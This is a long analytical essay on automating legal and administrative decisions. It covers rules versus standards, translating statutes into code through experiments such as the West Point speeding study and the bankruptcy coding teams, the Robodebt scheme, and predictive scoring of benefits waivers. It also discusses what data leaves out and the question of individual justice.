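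Putting a figure on e also takes a moral judgement, because the model does not determine how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the rule wrongly refuses a waiver in one case in 50 and wrongly grants one in another case in 50. If a wrong refusal does 1,000 of harm and a wrong waiver does 500, e is 30, as above. If officials applying the standard make each mistake half as often, their e is 15. If the legislature decides that refusing someone in real hardship does 3,000 of harm, e rises to 70 for the rule and 35 for the officials. The rule then has to cover more than 12,000 cases, rather than 5,143, before it is cheaper than the standard.

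Cheaper computing can also favour rules. If software helped lawmakers find and test conditions, and drafting the rule cost 50,000 instead of 200,000, the rule would cost less than having officials apply the standard after only 857 cases. The model therefore does not predict whether machines will make law more rule-like or more open.

### A command for every situation

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predicted that technology would make it unnecessary to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would enact a goal, and machines would translate it into a "vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios". A person facing a legal choice would receive only the command that fitted their situation, which Casey and Niblett call a micro-directive. It would be as clear as a rule and as closely fitted to circumstances as a standard. Traffic offers a rough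 comparison. A give-way sign, like a standard, leaves drivers to judge what is safe, while a stop sign, like a rule, makes everyone halt even at an empty junction. A traffic light with sensors, like a micro-directive, responds to the time of day and the cars nearby but shows the driver only red or green.

For the benefits office, this would mean enacting an aim, such as recovering public money unless recovery does more harm than good. When the computer found the overpayment, it would combine the claimant's income, rent, taxi fares and hospital records, and send her an instruction either to repay nothing or to repay 40 a month from September. She wouldn't have to guess what "hardship" meant, and no official could change its meaning after reading her letter.

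In the 1990s, Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, and the state's Supreme Court struck the law down because drivers could not tell what it required. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* suggests that an app could now search past decisions, take account of the road and the weather, and predict the speed that a court would accept. On this view, prediction removes the main drawback of standards, so legislatures should use more of them. Casey and Niblett, by contrast, expect commands to replace standards, but both arguments assume that a machine can correctly predict how a standard applies.

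*A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* is more doubtful. It compares the ambition to turn law into software with earlier attempts to replace all standards with rules, and expects most such efforts to fail in the same way. That record is evidence against hand-written lists, but weaker evidence about micro-directives, which no drafter would write out and whose conditions could run to thousands for a single claimant. Hart's point about the limits of foresight applies more directly, since somebody would have to foresee "all possible scenarios" to compile a catalogue for them. A system that works out its command only when the case arrives doesn't need such a catalogue, but it settles the norm's content at the moment of decision, which in Kaplow's terms means it is applying a standard.

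### Who sets the goal

A machine that translates a goal into commands needs a precise goal. If lawmakers tell it only to minimise road deaths, it will set every speed limit at zero. They have to specify how many minutes of delay they would accept to prevent one accident, and set similar trade-offs for fuel and pollution. With an ordinary law they can avoid this, either by choosing a round number without saying why or by writing "reasonable" and leaving the courts to work it out. One of Stephenson's explanations for delegation is that legislators can't agree, and a vague word is useful to them because it hides the disagreement.

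Some decisions suit the method better than others because their purpose is clearer. Many places state the purpose of bail fairly clearly. Judges weigh the risk that a defendant will flee or commit a crime against the burden of locking that person up. Sentencing has several purposes, including deterrence and deserved punishment, which can call for different sentences for the same crime. Supporters of personalised law concede that disagreement about what a law is for may prove a bigger obstacle than a lack of data.

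One way around this is to train a predictive model on past decisions, though it will also learn the officials' habits and prejudices. This approach assumes that the officials all weighed the competing considerations in the same way. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this assumption in Harris County, Texas. The county had once set bail for minor offences by a rigid schedule, which kept many poor defendants in jail because they could not pay. After a court-approved settlement in 2019, magistrates had more freedom to weigh the individual case. The researchers took more than 22,000 cases decided by 21 magistrates and fitted short decision trees to each magistrate's choices. These trees are chains of yes-or-no questions about such things as age and earlier warrants.

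For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a small decision tree reproduced at least 85% of the decisions. A formula that always refused release without cash bail would have done nearly as well overall, because the magistrates refused it in 82.5% of cases. The 85% figure also leaves out the cases that no good tree could explain, which made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's total. A tree fitted to one magistrate predicted another's decisions poorly, and two magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. In similar cases, magistrates matched their own earlier decisions 76% of the time but one another's only about 55%. In practice, the magistrates seem to have turned one legal standard into many private rules. A model trained on all the decisions together would end that inequality, but by adopting a mixture that no magistrate had chosen and no legislature had approved.

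When Manchanda and colleagues read a sample of the unexplained files, every one involved a recording error, charges from outside the county, or details the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. That last kind of detail is a large part of the reason for having a standard.

Language models have changed this problem since Casey and Niblett wrote, because an office can use one without assigning a weight to any factor. The factors are still weighted, but the weighting now depends on the model's training and on whoever wrote its instructions. Endicott and Yeung (2021) raise an objection to personalised law that greater accuracy wouldn't answer. They argue that the state should pursue it only where it respects both individuals' agency and its own. A claimant who simply obeys a message has not worked out what the law asks of her, and a state that forwards the message has not really decided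 anything. Their objection is a form of the claim of answerability.

### How law changes when nobody contests it

Standards get much of their content from disputes. A claimant refuses to pay, a tribunal decides whether caring for a neighbour counts, and later officials follow the decision. Kaplow's model includes this process, since each binding decision turns part of a standard into a rule and makes the next case cheaper. If everyone can predict the result, fewer people will go to court and there will be fewer new decisions. Weber, in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, examines the extreme case, in which the legal system becomes perfectly predictable. The man whose neighbour is dying would receive a command to repay and would probably pay, because a reliable forecast showed he would lose.

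Letting one formula decide every case also makes it harder to measure whether too many people are detained. When a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court. Researchers can estimate this because more lenient judges release some people whom stricter colleagues would have held. With a single formula, this variation disappears. The authorities would then have to release some defendants at random to learn whether the formula was too strict, which would be hard to justify to those who stayed in jail.

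Human judges also change without anyone planning it, as they grow older, read the news and retire. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) point out in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* that the US Supreme Court seemed to change its views after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and again after the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib became public. Software stays the same until somebody updates it. That isn't always worse, because an update can be deliberate, public and quick, whereas judges may take a generation to change their minds. But someone has to notice that an update is needed, and contested cases are one of the main ways officials find out.

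### Equity and the price of codified justice

Re and Solow-Niederman distinguish "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgement in the individual case, from "codified justice", which applies standard procedures to a set of facts. They expect AI to shift courts towards codified justice, in large part for financial reasons. According to a review of their article on the legal site Jotwell, codified justice is relatively cheap, and companies can sell it by promising speed and consistency. The review cites the American sentencing guidelines and the tables that officials use to decide disability claims as examples of codified justice that are older than AI.

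The article is a forecast, and part of it is now dated. It raised the concern that machines would neglect sincerity and remorse because these seldom appear in data, but a language model can at least read a letter of apology. Its economic argument has held up better. When a machine decides a file for 5, an hour of an official's time seems extravagant, even if the official would have decided the file more justly.

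Re and Solow-Niederman consider several responses. Governments could experiment in low-stakes cases, try to program some equity into the system, divide the work between people and machines, or take a larger part in shaping the market for the technology. They think the last is the most promising. Football is an example of divided work, according to Jotwell. Video generally settles whether a goal was scored, but the referee uses it only as advice on penalties and sendings-off, where fairness matters as well as the letter of the rules. Goals and penalties are easy to tell apart, but a benefits office can't always tell which cases call for mercy until somebody has read the files.

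The article's most troubling suggestion is that governments may change the law to make it easier to automate. Under some American murder laws, a court must decide whether the killer had a "malignant heart", a moral judgement that is hard for a machine to make. If machines handled the rest of the trial well, that judgement could seem a waste of time, and a legislature might replace it with something easier to measure. Parliament could likewise replace "hardship" with income after rent. The machine's recorded error rate would then fall almost to zero, because facts about the woman's father would no longer be legally relevant.

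## What happens when a statute is translated into a program

Governments often automate a law without rewriting it first, so programmers have to turn a statute written for people into instructions for a computer. They have to make choices at every step, and several experiments have tested how similar different people's choices are.

### From text to code

Translation starts with choosing which provisions to code. The invented benefits office might code only the sentence on waiver, or also the rules that define an overpayment. Working with Australian copyright law, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) found in *Encoding legislation* that a section's meaning often depends on definitions elsewhere in the same Act, on other Acts and on court decisions. A team that codes only one section can easily miss these.

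The coders then name the elementary facts, which are statements that the program treats as either true or false. "Income is below 1,200" is an easy one. Joosten and Montoya García (2024), in *Le Nozze di Giustizia*, give the example of a rule that limits drivers in an industrial area to 35 kilometres an hour when it rains. A satellite signal can show where the car is, and an instrument can measure its speed, but someone has to judge whether fine droplets hanging in the air count as rain. The program can then reason with complete precision from that judgement, even if the judgement is wrong.

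Next come if-then rules and their exceptions. Witt and colleagues used a logic in which one rule can defeat another:

r: A ⇒ C

s: B ⇒ not-C

s > r

In the benefits case, A could be "the office overpaid the claimant", C "recover the money" and B "income is below 1,200". If a claimant earns 1,100, r and s both apply and contradict each other. The third line gives s priority, so the office doesn't recover the money. Without that line, the program would reach no conclusion. For the woman on 1,230, only r applies, so the office recovers the money. If the drafters later want to recover money from people who hid their savings, they can add a rule t with priority over s without changing the earlier lines.

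Statutes often state a general rule and then qualify it in later paragraphs. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) works through section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts profit on the sale of a home if the owner has lived there for two of the past five years. Later paragraphs cap the exemption at $250,000, so a single owner with a $300,000 profit pays tax on $50,000. A married couple filing jointly can usually exempt up to $500,000 and would pay nothing on the same profit. But if one of them used the exemption on another home a year earlier, the couple's limit is the sum of what each could have claimed if unmarried, which is $250,000 for one spouse and nothing for the other.

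Finally, the coders decide what to ask the user. The general rule holds unless someone establishes an exception, so the program will never apply an exception that its form doesn't ask about.

### Which laws suit a computer

In 1956, the American lawyer Layman Allen proposed using symbolic logic to remove ambiguity from statutes, though he thought courts would still have to fill some gaps. Thirty years later, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues translated the British Nationality Act into a program that determined whether a person qualified for citizenship. They had trouble with the provision on abandoned babies. The Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom has a parent whose status makes the child a citizen, unless someone shows otherwise. A new fact can therefore overturn a conclusion the program has already reached, which ordinary deductive logic does not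 allow. One later way to handle this was to give some rules priority over others.

According to Merigoux and colleagues, programs of this kind never caught on in the large organisations that run legal software. Interest has revived under the name Rules as Code, a movement that includes projects to code existing statutes and to draft a law and its program together. Catala, a programming language for translating law into code, places each piece of code beside the paragraph of law it translates, so that a lawyer and a programmer can check them together.

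Surden (2011), in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis*, proposed a test of which laws a computer can apply. He argued that officials must choose which law applies, which facts count, what the words mean and whether to make an exception. The fewer real choices they have, the more predictable the outcome and the better a computer can work it out. He contrasted disputes about free speech with personal income tax, where most of the law is in one place, employers report wages on standard forms, and words such as "spouse" are rarely in doubt. The US tax authority routinely accepts returns prepared with software.

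Part of Surden's evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because tax software may look more accurate than it would if officials examined every return. They audited only slightly more than 1% of returns, and Surden suggested that they tend to let reasonable mistakes pass. His thesis is that income tax needs less judgement than most areas of law, not that it needs none.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

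Surden also gave the example of speeding, observing that drivers who stay below the limit can be fairly sure they are obeying it. A program that issues tickets has to deal with drivers above the limit, which turned out to be harder. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay and colleagues gave 52 programmers the recorded speeds of a car on an hour-long commute and the speed limits along the way. Each programmer, working alone, wrote software to count violations and issue mock tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets at all to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*.

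Suppose a car's computer records the speed once a second. The driver is slightly over the limit for 40 seconds, drops below it for 5, and goes over it again for 20. A program that counts every reading over the limit issues 60 tickets. One that counts continuous stretches issues two, and one that counts journeys issues one. One that ignores anything less than five miles an hour over the limit may issue none. All four compare the same speeds with the same limit. The law sets that limit but doesn't define when one offence ends and the next begins, a question that seldom came up when a police officer took a single reading with a speed gun.

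The programmers were computer science students at the US military academy at West Point and had two weeks for the task. Some were told to follow the letter of the law, and their programs often issued far more tickets than a police officer would, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The car exceeded the speed limit on hills even when its cruise control was set exactly to that limit. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that all but one of the programmers said no when the researchers asked whether they would drive on roads policed by their own software. The other said she would if she could write in a secret exemption for herself.

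The range of results overstates how much programmers would disagree on their own, because the researchers deliberately gave different groups different instructions. Some programmers also received a detailed specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. A legislature could make the missing decisions in a few sentences, so the experiment doesn't support the claim that a statute cannot be fully written into code. It does show that programmers will make those decisions unless someone makes them openly. Shay's team therefore warned against leaving the work to contractors, since a choice that looks technical may need someone with the authority to make rules.

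### Three lawyers and a copyright act

The West Point students had no legal training, which might have made them less likely to agree. In late 2020, Witt and colleagues asked three legally trained research assistants to code parts of the Australian Copyright Act. In the first week, each worked alone on exceptions that allow people to use protected work for purposes such as research, parody and news reporting. At the start of the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on a list of elementary facts. They then separately coded sections on what copyright covers and what infringes it.

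For each pair of coders, the researchers divided the number of items both had written by the average number each had written. If one coder wrote 60 rules and another 40, with 10 in common, their similarity would be 10 divided by 50, or 20%. The figures below are averages over the three pairs. "Cleaned" means that the researchers had standardised the names, by removing words such as "the" and putting verbs in the present tense, and repaired rules that would not run.

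| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary facts, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Elementary facts, cleaned | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, cleaned | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The 1.01% seems to come from a single shared rule. Two of the coders wrote 43 and 24 rules in the second week, so one rule in common gives them a similarity of about 3%, and neither of the other two pairs shared any.

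These figures compare the programs' wording and structure, so two programs can give the same answer in every case and still score zero. One coder might write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule, while another writes "if A, then C" and "if B, then C" as two. The figures therefore don't mean that the coders disagreed about 99% of the law. Much of the apparent disagreement disappeared with cleaning, which mainly changed names. A better test would have run all three programs on the same cases and counted how often their answers differed.

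Some of the remaining differences concerned the law. The Act lists matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether copying for research or study is fair. Two coders wrote a duty to consider these matters, but the third wrote the matters as plain facts, with no duty to consider them. One coder also treated "research or study" as a single fact, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately.

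Agreeing on the facts beforehand probably helped, but the experiment can't show by how much. There were only three coders, they already worked together, and they coded different sections in the two weeks. High similarity wouldn't prove the code correct either, because all three could have made the same mistake.

### Hardship in fifteen programs

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, checked whether programs gave the right answers. They used an extract from the US Bankruptcy Code that lists debts a person still owes after bankruptcy. It covers debts from fraud, child support and similar family payments, and some student debts unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Part of the extract is clear, because courts agree that each kind of debt must be considered separately. But "undue hardship" is open to interpretation, and courts use two different tests for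 it.

Fifteen teams had up to five hours to build an online questionnaire that would show people whether the extract applied to them. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Only two of the fifteen tools got the clear part right, one from each type of team. Some questionnaires ended once a user reported owing child support, so a person who also had student loans would never learn that bankruptcy might cancel those loans. Several teams took the extract to mean that people could escape a debt from fraud by enrolling as students. This seemed wrong to one pair, but they concluded that it was what the text meant.

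Having a law student on the team did little to prevent such errors, which affected five of the six mixed teams and eight of the nine others. The law students mostly understood the extract, but they passed it on through outlines and flowcharts that often left out what should happen after a user answered "yes", and their partners filled in the gaps. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing the tool. In the one mixed team that succeeded, the law student kept returning to the law with the programmer and tried to understand the code. With only fifteen teams, the experiment can't rule out that lawyers help somewhat, but it shows that including one doesn't guarantee that a team will avoid these errors.

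The teams dealt with "undue hardship" in five ways:

| Treatment of "undue hardship" | Computer scientists only | With a law student |
|---|---|---|
| Left it out, so no student debt could qualify | 1 | 0 |
| Repeated the phrase and let the user interpret it | 6 | 0 |
| Borrowed a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Used a stricter and more definite test | 0 | 5 |
| Sent the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

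None of the teams without a law student noticed that the phrase was ambiguous. Six of them asked users whether repayment would cause undue hardship, which is faithful to the text but useless to someone using the tool to find out.

The law students did notice the ambiguity, and most resolved it against the debtor. Under the test most US courts use, debtors must show that they couldn't keep up a "minimal" standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Many students replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above it. One team asked whether users would be unable to afford food, water or other basic necessities, but judges have allowed debtors small comforts such as a television or a pet. The students chose these tests because they thought a program needed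 a definite boundary, not because they wanted to be harsh, but the definite tests available were stricter than the law. A programmer would be tempted by the invented office's 1,200 limit in the same way.

Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists, but none of the six law students, said they would let court clerks record their tool's output as the official result of a case. Escher and colleagues caution that their conditions were more like those of a weekend coding event or a small charity's project than those of a company that has refined its tax software for decades. Still, most of the tools failed on the part of the law that would have been suitable for a computer under Surden's test, so a clear law isn't enough to produce good code, though it may be necessary.

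Preparation seems to make a large difference. In *Explainability by design*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) trained volunteers in a logic much like the one above and kept the 14 who passed a test. These coders followed written guidelines, for instance to turn "a sale is a contract" into the rule "if something is a sale, then it is a contract", and corrected one another's work. They coded seven Italian legal texts, and on average about 6% of the test scenarios contained errors. Cristani and colleagues concluded that legal coding is reliable, but acknowledged that the error rate would have been higher if different people had coded the laws and the scenarios.

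Coding took about four seconds per character, or two hours a page. At that speed, one trained person could code the 435,939 characters of the Italian Criminal Code in about 484 hours, or twelve working weeks, not counting test scenarios. That is a short time for a national code, and it weakens the objection that coding takes too much work where the law is fairly clear. But even with careful coding, the coders reached contradictory conclusions about a scenario in which a man poisons the brother who has abused him for years, because one of them thought the abuse amounted to provocation and should count in the man's favour.

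### Robodebt

The Australian government scheme widely known as Robodebt shows what a coding error can do at scale. The system matched data automatically and raised debts against people it flagged as overpaid. Its central error was to spread income for a longer period, such as a year, evenly over the fortnights, when benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a man earns 2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a year, or 26,000 in total. He then loses his job and lives on benefits for the other 13, earning nothing. The full benefit is 600 a fortnight, reduced by half of any income above 200, so he was entitled to the full amount and received it. The program, however, divides 26,000 by 26 and assigns him an income of 1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which he earned nothing. This reduces his calculated entitlement by 400 a fortnight, to 200. Over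 the 13 fortnights on benefits, the program calculates a debt of 5,200, although he owes nothing.

The rule about fortnightly income was clear and contained no open-textured words. The program calculated its average correctly, but the law required the income for each fortnight. The average gives the right result for someone who earns the same amount all year, but not for people whose earnings stop and start, which is a common reason for claiming benefits.

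According to Witt and colleagues, the government raised hundreds of thousands of debts in error. A class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia*, led to a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court called the scheme "a shameful chapter". A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, reported in July 2023. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the scheme as a documented case of automated decisions causing widespread harm without adequate legal control.

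Accounts differ on how the mistake happened. Witt and colleagues describe the legal errors as inadvertent, in which case earlier checks against the law might have caught them. Escher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the developers could have followed standards proposed by lawyers and officials but chose a design that saved the government money. If that is right, a better programming language would not have prevented Robodebt, because the people in charge had reasons to prefer the wrong formula.

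### Finding mistakes by writing code

Supporters of coding reply that writing a law as a program is a good way to find its faults early. Merigoux and colleagues coded the French family benefits, which are spread over 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. When they compared their program with the code behind the official online calculator, they found that the official code applied an income cap to families with one child in France's overseas territories, whom the law exempts. The calculator's developers corrected the error.

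They also learned from interviews that programmers in a French agency worked from a description written by the legal department, often without looking at the statute, and spent hours on the phone clarifying it. When programmers code the statute itself line by line with a lawyer present, those questions come up sooner. The speeding experiment suggests something similar, since a legislature that tried to code its speed limit would soon discover that it had not defined what counts as a single offence.

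Lawyers may still miss errors in code they check. Merigoux and colleagues showed part of their program for section 121 to 18 French law students and deliberately reversed one comparison, so that "at most" became "at least". After a short introduction and a discussion, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of the seven had spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues reasonably found this encouraging after a two-hour session on foreign tax law, but a public agency would need reviewers to catch errors much more often.

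A program can also refer a question to a person. Witt's coders put an asterisk beside facts that needed human interpretation, such as whether a newspaper had given "sufficient acknowledgment" of a work. The invented office could code its income limits and send any claim that mentions illness to an official. Referring questions in this way answers much of the case against hand-written programs, but only where the coders notice the doubt. Most of Escher's teams saw no doubt about "undue hardship". A program that required payslips before raising a debt would have avoided Robodebt's central error, but its designers would first have had to accept that an average was not good enough.

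Language models could make coding much cheaper. Cristani and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that experiments in automatic translation had been "quite disappointing so far", though this is weak evidence about newer models. A capable model might write rules far faster than two hours a page and detect a reversed comparison. But if the legislature never defined what counts as a single offence in a speed-limit law, the model could not find that definition there. An agency could, however, have several models code the same provision separately, run the programs on thousands of invented cases and refer every disagreement to someone with authority to decide it. Agreement between the programs would be less informative than disagreement, because models trained on similar text may misread a statute in the same way. Several of Escher's teams, working independently, made the same mistake of finding a way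 to escape fraud debts that did not exist.

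## What is left out when a case is turned into data

An agency that can't write satisfactory conditions for hardship may instead use a predictive model, in which past cases determine how much each fact counts. People still have to decide what the model should predict, which facts it may use and where to set the cutoff score. They also have to turn each case into entries the model can use, which leaves out many of the claimant's circumstances.

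### From old files to a score

Suppose the invented benefits office wants a model for its waiver requests. It first chooses rent arrears within six months of recovery as the target, the outcome the model will predict. It then chooses the features, the recorded facts the model may use. Its files contain monthly income, monthly rent and whether the person has fallen behind with rent before.

A computer then takes several thousand old cases in which the office recovered the money, marking each one 1 if arrears followed and 0 if they did not. It searches for the weights that bring the formula's predictions closest to these outcomes, usually by making the sum of the squared differences as small as possible. The result might be:

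risk = 0.50 − 0.0003 × income + 0.0004 × rent + 0.20 × earlier arrears

The last feature is 1 for someone with earlier arrears and 0 for everyone else. The woman nursing her father earns 1,230, pays 600 in rent and has never missed a payment, so her score is 0.50 − 0.369 + 0.24, or about 0.37. If the office waives debts only for scores above 0.40, she has to repay. A man with the same income and rent who missed a payment last year scores 0.57 and repays nothing. She may have paid her rent by skipping meals, but the files don't record that.

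Nobody at the office decided that earlier arrears should add 0.20. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* explains that officials who draft criteria by hand argue about how much each one should count. Officials who commission a model argue mainly about the target, and the weights are then set to predict it as accurately as possible. The weights also depend on the old files. The office recovered money mostly from people its staff thought could afford it, so the formula is based on cases that probably leave out those in the worst trouble.

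### Where the judgement went

The choice of target can matter more than any later step in building an algorithm. An American healthcare system used an algorithm to pick patients for a programme of extra care, and its developers chose future healthcare costs as the target, apparently as a stand-in for need. Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, partly because they received less care, so the algorithm underestimated how much the programme would help them. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* adds that the healthcare system's real aim may have been to save money, in which case the target suited the goal and the goal itself was bad.

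Choosing features also takes moral judgement. Tatiana Dancy's *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* (2026) lists facts that can raise an offender's risk score, including financial stress, parental neglect and experiences of domestic violence. A sentencing judge might well treat a neglected childhood as a reason for leniency, but the formula counts it against the offender because it predicts arrest or conviction. Legislators sometimes exclude a fact even though it predicts well. Many American states limit how far car insurers may count events such as the death of a spouse or parent, since people can't control them.

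The threshold hides a judgement as well. Let H be the harm of recovering money from someone who then falls into arrears, and W the cost of waiving the debt of someone who would have coped. At risk p, recovery does an expected harm of pH, while a waiver has an expected cost of (1 − p)W. The office should therefore waive the debt when

p > W / (W + H)

If W is 500 and H is 1,000, the threshold is one third, and the woman with a score of 0.37 doesn't have to repay. An office that picks 0.40 because it is a round number has in effect decided, perhaps without discussing it, that a wrong refusal is only one and a half times as bad as a wrong waiver.

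Often a budget sets the threshold. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, analyse schemes in which an agency ranks groups by need and serves them in order until the money runs out. If there are 200 places for groups of 100, 200 and 300 people, ranked from most to least needy, everyone in the first group gets a place, half of the second group do, and nobody in the third does. If the agency then loses 100 places, the second group gets nothing, although its members' needs have not changed.

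Writing rules by hand does not make an agency more honest about its choices. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang found that American housing authorities rank veterans above households burdened by high rents, and rarely say why. Setting an explicit target would at least have forced the authorities to state their goal. A model can make some policy choices easier to see if the agency publishes the model's target and threshold and someone outside the agency can object.

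### Hides and acres

Even with a better target, the contents of the files would remain a problem. In *The Limits of Data*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that collecting data at scale always removes context. Nguyen starts from the historian Theodore Porter's description of information as communication between people who don't know one another and so have no personal basis for shared understanding. An entry has to mean the same thing to the clerk who types it and to an analyst who has never visited the office, so it has to leave out anything that only someone there would understand.

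Porter's *Trust in Numbers* illustrates this with the measurement of land. A "hide" was the amount of land that would support an average family. To measure one, an assessor had to know the soil, the fish in the river, the deer in the woods and what a drought would do to them all. Measuring in acres leaves all of this out, but a distant official can check the result. Societies tended to switch from hides to acres as they moved from local government to large central bureaucracies.

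Sorting cases into categories removes more detail. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who study classification systems, describe this as deliberate forgetting, because a category records how its cases differ from those in other categories but not how they differ from each other. The International Classification of Diseases has separate codes for falling off a chair, a bed and a commode. It has only "cliff" and "other" for falls in the natural world, which suggests that its designers had cities in mind. If the benefits office records the woman's reason for working less as "caring responsibilities", it puts her in the same category as someone who collects a niece from school on Fridays.

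An accurate entry can still lead to the wrong result. In one American system for deciding who needed a state-funded carer, assessors recorded whether the person had any foot problems. One assessor entered that there were none, because the person was an amputee. A human reader would have seen at once that this did not mean the person needed less care.

This argument shows that large datasets must lose something, but whether the loss matters depends on the decision. A blood-alcohol limit of 0.08% is a crude measure of who is fit to drive, since some people are impaired below it and others are not impaired above it. But any officer with a breathalyser can apply it and get roughly the same result. Acreage is also easier to check than local knowledge, which is richer but leaves people dependent on whoever has it. A tenant who thought the assessor had exaggerated his fishing could hardly prove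 it, whereas anyone with a measuring chain could measure the field again.

### Values without a common scale

Even with a complete record, the considerations in a case would still be hard to combine. Whoever decides on the waiver has to weigh relief for one exhausted woman against fairness to people who repaid in similar difficulty. A score has to put both on one scale, and some philosophers doubt that a common scale always exists.

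Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. His test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose an official, after careful thought, finds neither waiving nor recovering the debt of 900 better. If the two options were equal, any small gain on one side would settle the matter, so the official should recover the money if the debt turned out to be 910. But ten more in the public purse doesn't settle it, so the options were not equal. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), accepted that such cases exist but argued that the options can still be compared because they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

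Two scores can only be equal, or one higher than the other, with no fourth relation. A formula therefore always gives some weight to a small difference, which can decide a case near the threshold. An official who waives a debt has to explain why mercy came first in that case, and others can challenge the explanation. Whoever builds a scoring model decides how much mercy counts against fairness for every claimant, perhaps without noticing. The designers could combine several goals into one target, but according to *When is automated decision making legitimate?* this soon becomes unwieldy and rarely gets much debate.

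Sceptics reply that the official may not know which option is better, in which case the small improvement proves nothing about value. A more practical objection is that officials also have to choose. If waiver and recovery are on a par, two conscientious officials can decide the same case differently without either being wrong, but the claimant who has to pay will find that hard to accept. An agency might reasonably prefer a fixed exchange rate that treats everyone alike. The argument from incommensurability therefore gives more support to requiring somebody to defend the rate in public than to having no rate at all.

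### Each case on its own merits

*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. This idea often lies behind calls for human involvement, and Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. He distinguishes it from consistency and non-discrimination, so a model that satisfied both could still fall short. A predictive model can't provide individual justice, because its score is only a generalisation from earlier cases.

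Frederick Schauer's *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* raises the question of whether people can provide individual treatment either. An insurer charges more for a red sports car because such cars have more accidents, and a skilled driver protests that she should be treated as an individual. The insurer installs a device that records how she drives and lowers her premium. Even this seemingly individual treatment relies on comparison, because the insurer can interpret her recordings only by comparing them with those of other drivers. Her real complaint was that the insurer had ignored a relevant fact, namely how she drives. Officials also rely on comparison with other cases. They know that nursing a dying parent wears people out because they have done it themselves or met people who have.

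Taken literally, then, Binns's standard is one that officials cannot meet either. Part of the claim still holds, though. Schauer allows decision-makers to stop gathering facts when finding more would take more effort than the facts are worth. But a claimant can often supply the missing fact with very little effort, as the woman in the invented case did by writing her letter, and many automated systems give claimants no way to do so.

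Officials also generalise differently from predictive models, which can give weight to a fact only if enough past cases contain it. If a man is nursing the neighbour who brought him up, there may be no similar case in the files. An official who understands why caring for a parent matters can still see that the same reason applies to him, though officials may not do this reliably.

It also matters what the evidence is about. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) describes a pedestrian hit by a ride-sharing car. In one version, a witness who is right 80% of the time says it was an Uber. In the other, there is no witness, but 80% of such cars in the area are Ubers. The probability is the same, yet the witness seems a much better basis for holding Uber liable. The witness's reliability is itself a generalisation, so Schauer's point still holds. But if the car had belonged to a competitor,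 the witness would probably have said so, whereas the market share would still have been 80%. A doctor's letter about the claimant's father is like the witness's statement, while a figure for how people on 1,230 usually cope is like the market share.

This difference matters most in punishment. Sabera argues in *Beyond "Fairness"* that predictive tools in criminal justice infringe a right to be treated as an individual, even if they are made fairer or more accurate. That is plausible when the question is what someone deserves for a past act. It is less convincing for a waiver, because any official who decides whether recovery would cause hardship is also partly forecasting.

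Binns also warns that people added to an automated process may apply their judgement unevenly. If claimants must write a moving letter to reach an official, only those who write well will receive individual justice.

### Bank deposits in South Africa

A dispute over what records prove is now before South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal. The Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020, pays R370 a month to adults of working age with little or no income. Under the regulations, applicants must have "insufficient means", defined as not receiving "income or financial support", with a threshold of R624 a month. The South African Social Security Agency tested this automatically by searching government databases, including those on tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and checking with banks how much money had entered the applicant's account that month. It refused the grant if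 the deposits exceeded R624.

The trouble came from treating a deposit as income, not from statistics, since this was a fixed rule and not a predictive model. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that a deposit might be a loan, or money the applicant received for someone else. Suppose a man with no income lets his sister, who has no account, use his for her wages of R700. He loses the grant even though the bank's figure is correct. He could appeal, but the regulations barred evidence he had not submitted with his application, and the online form had no place for it.

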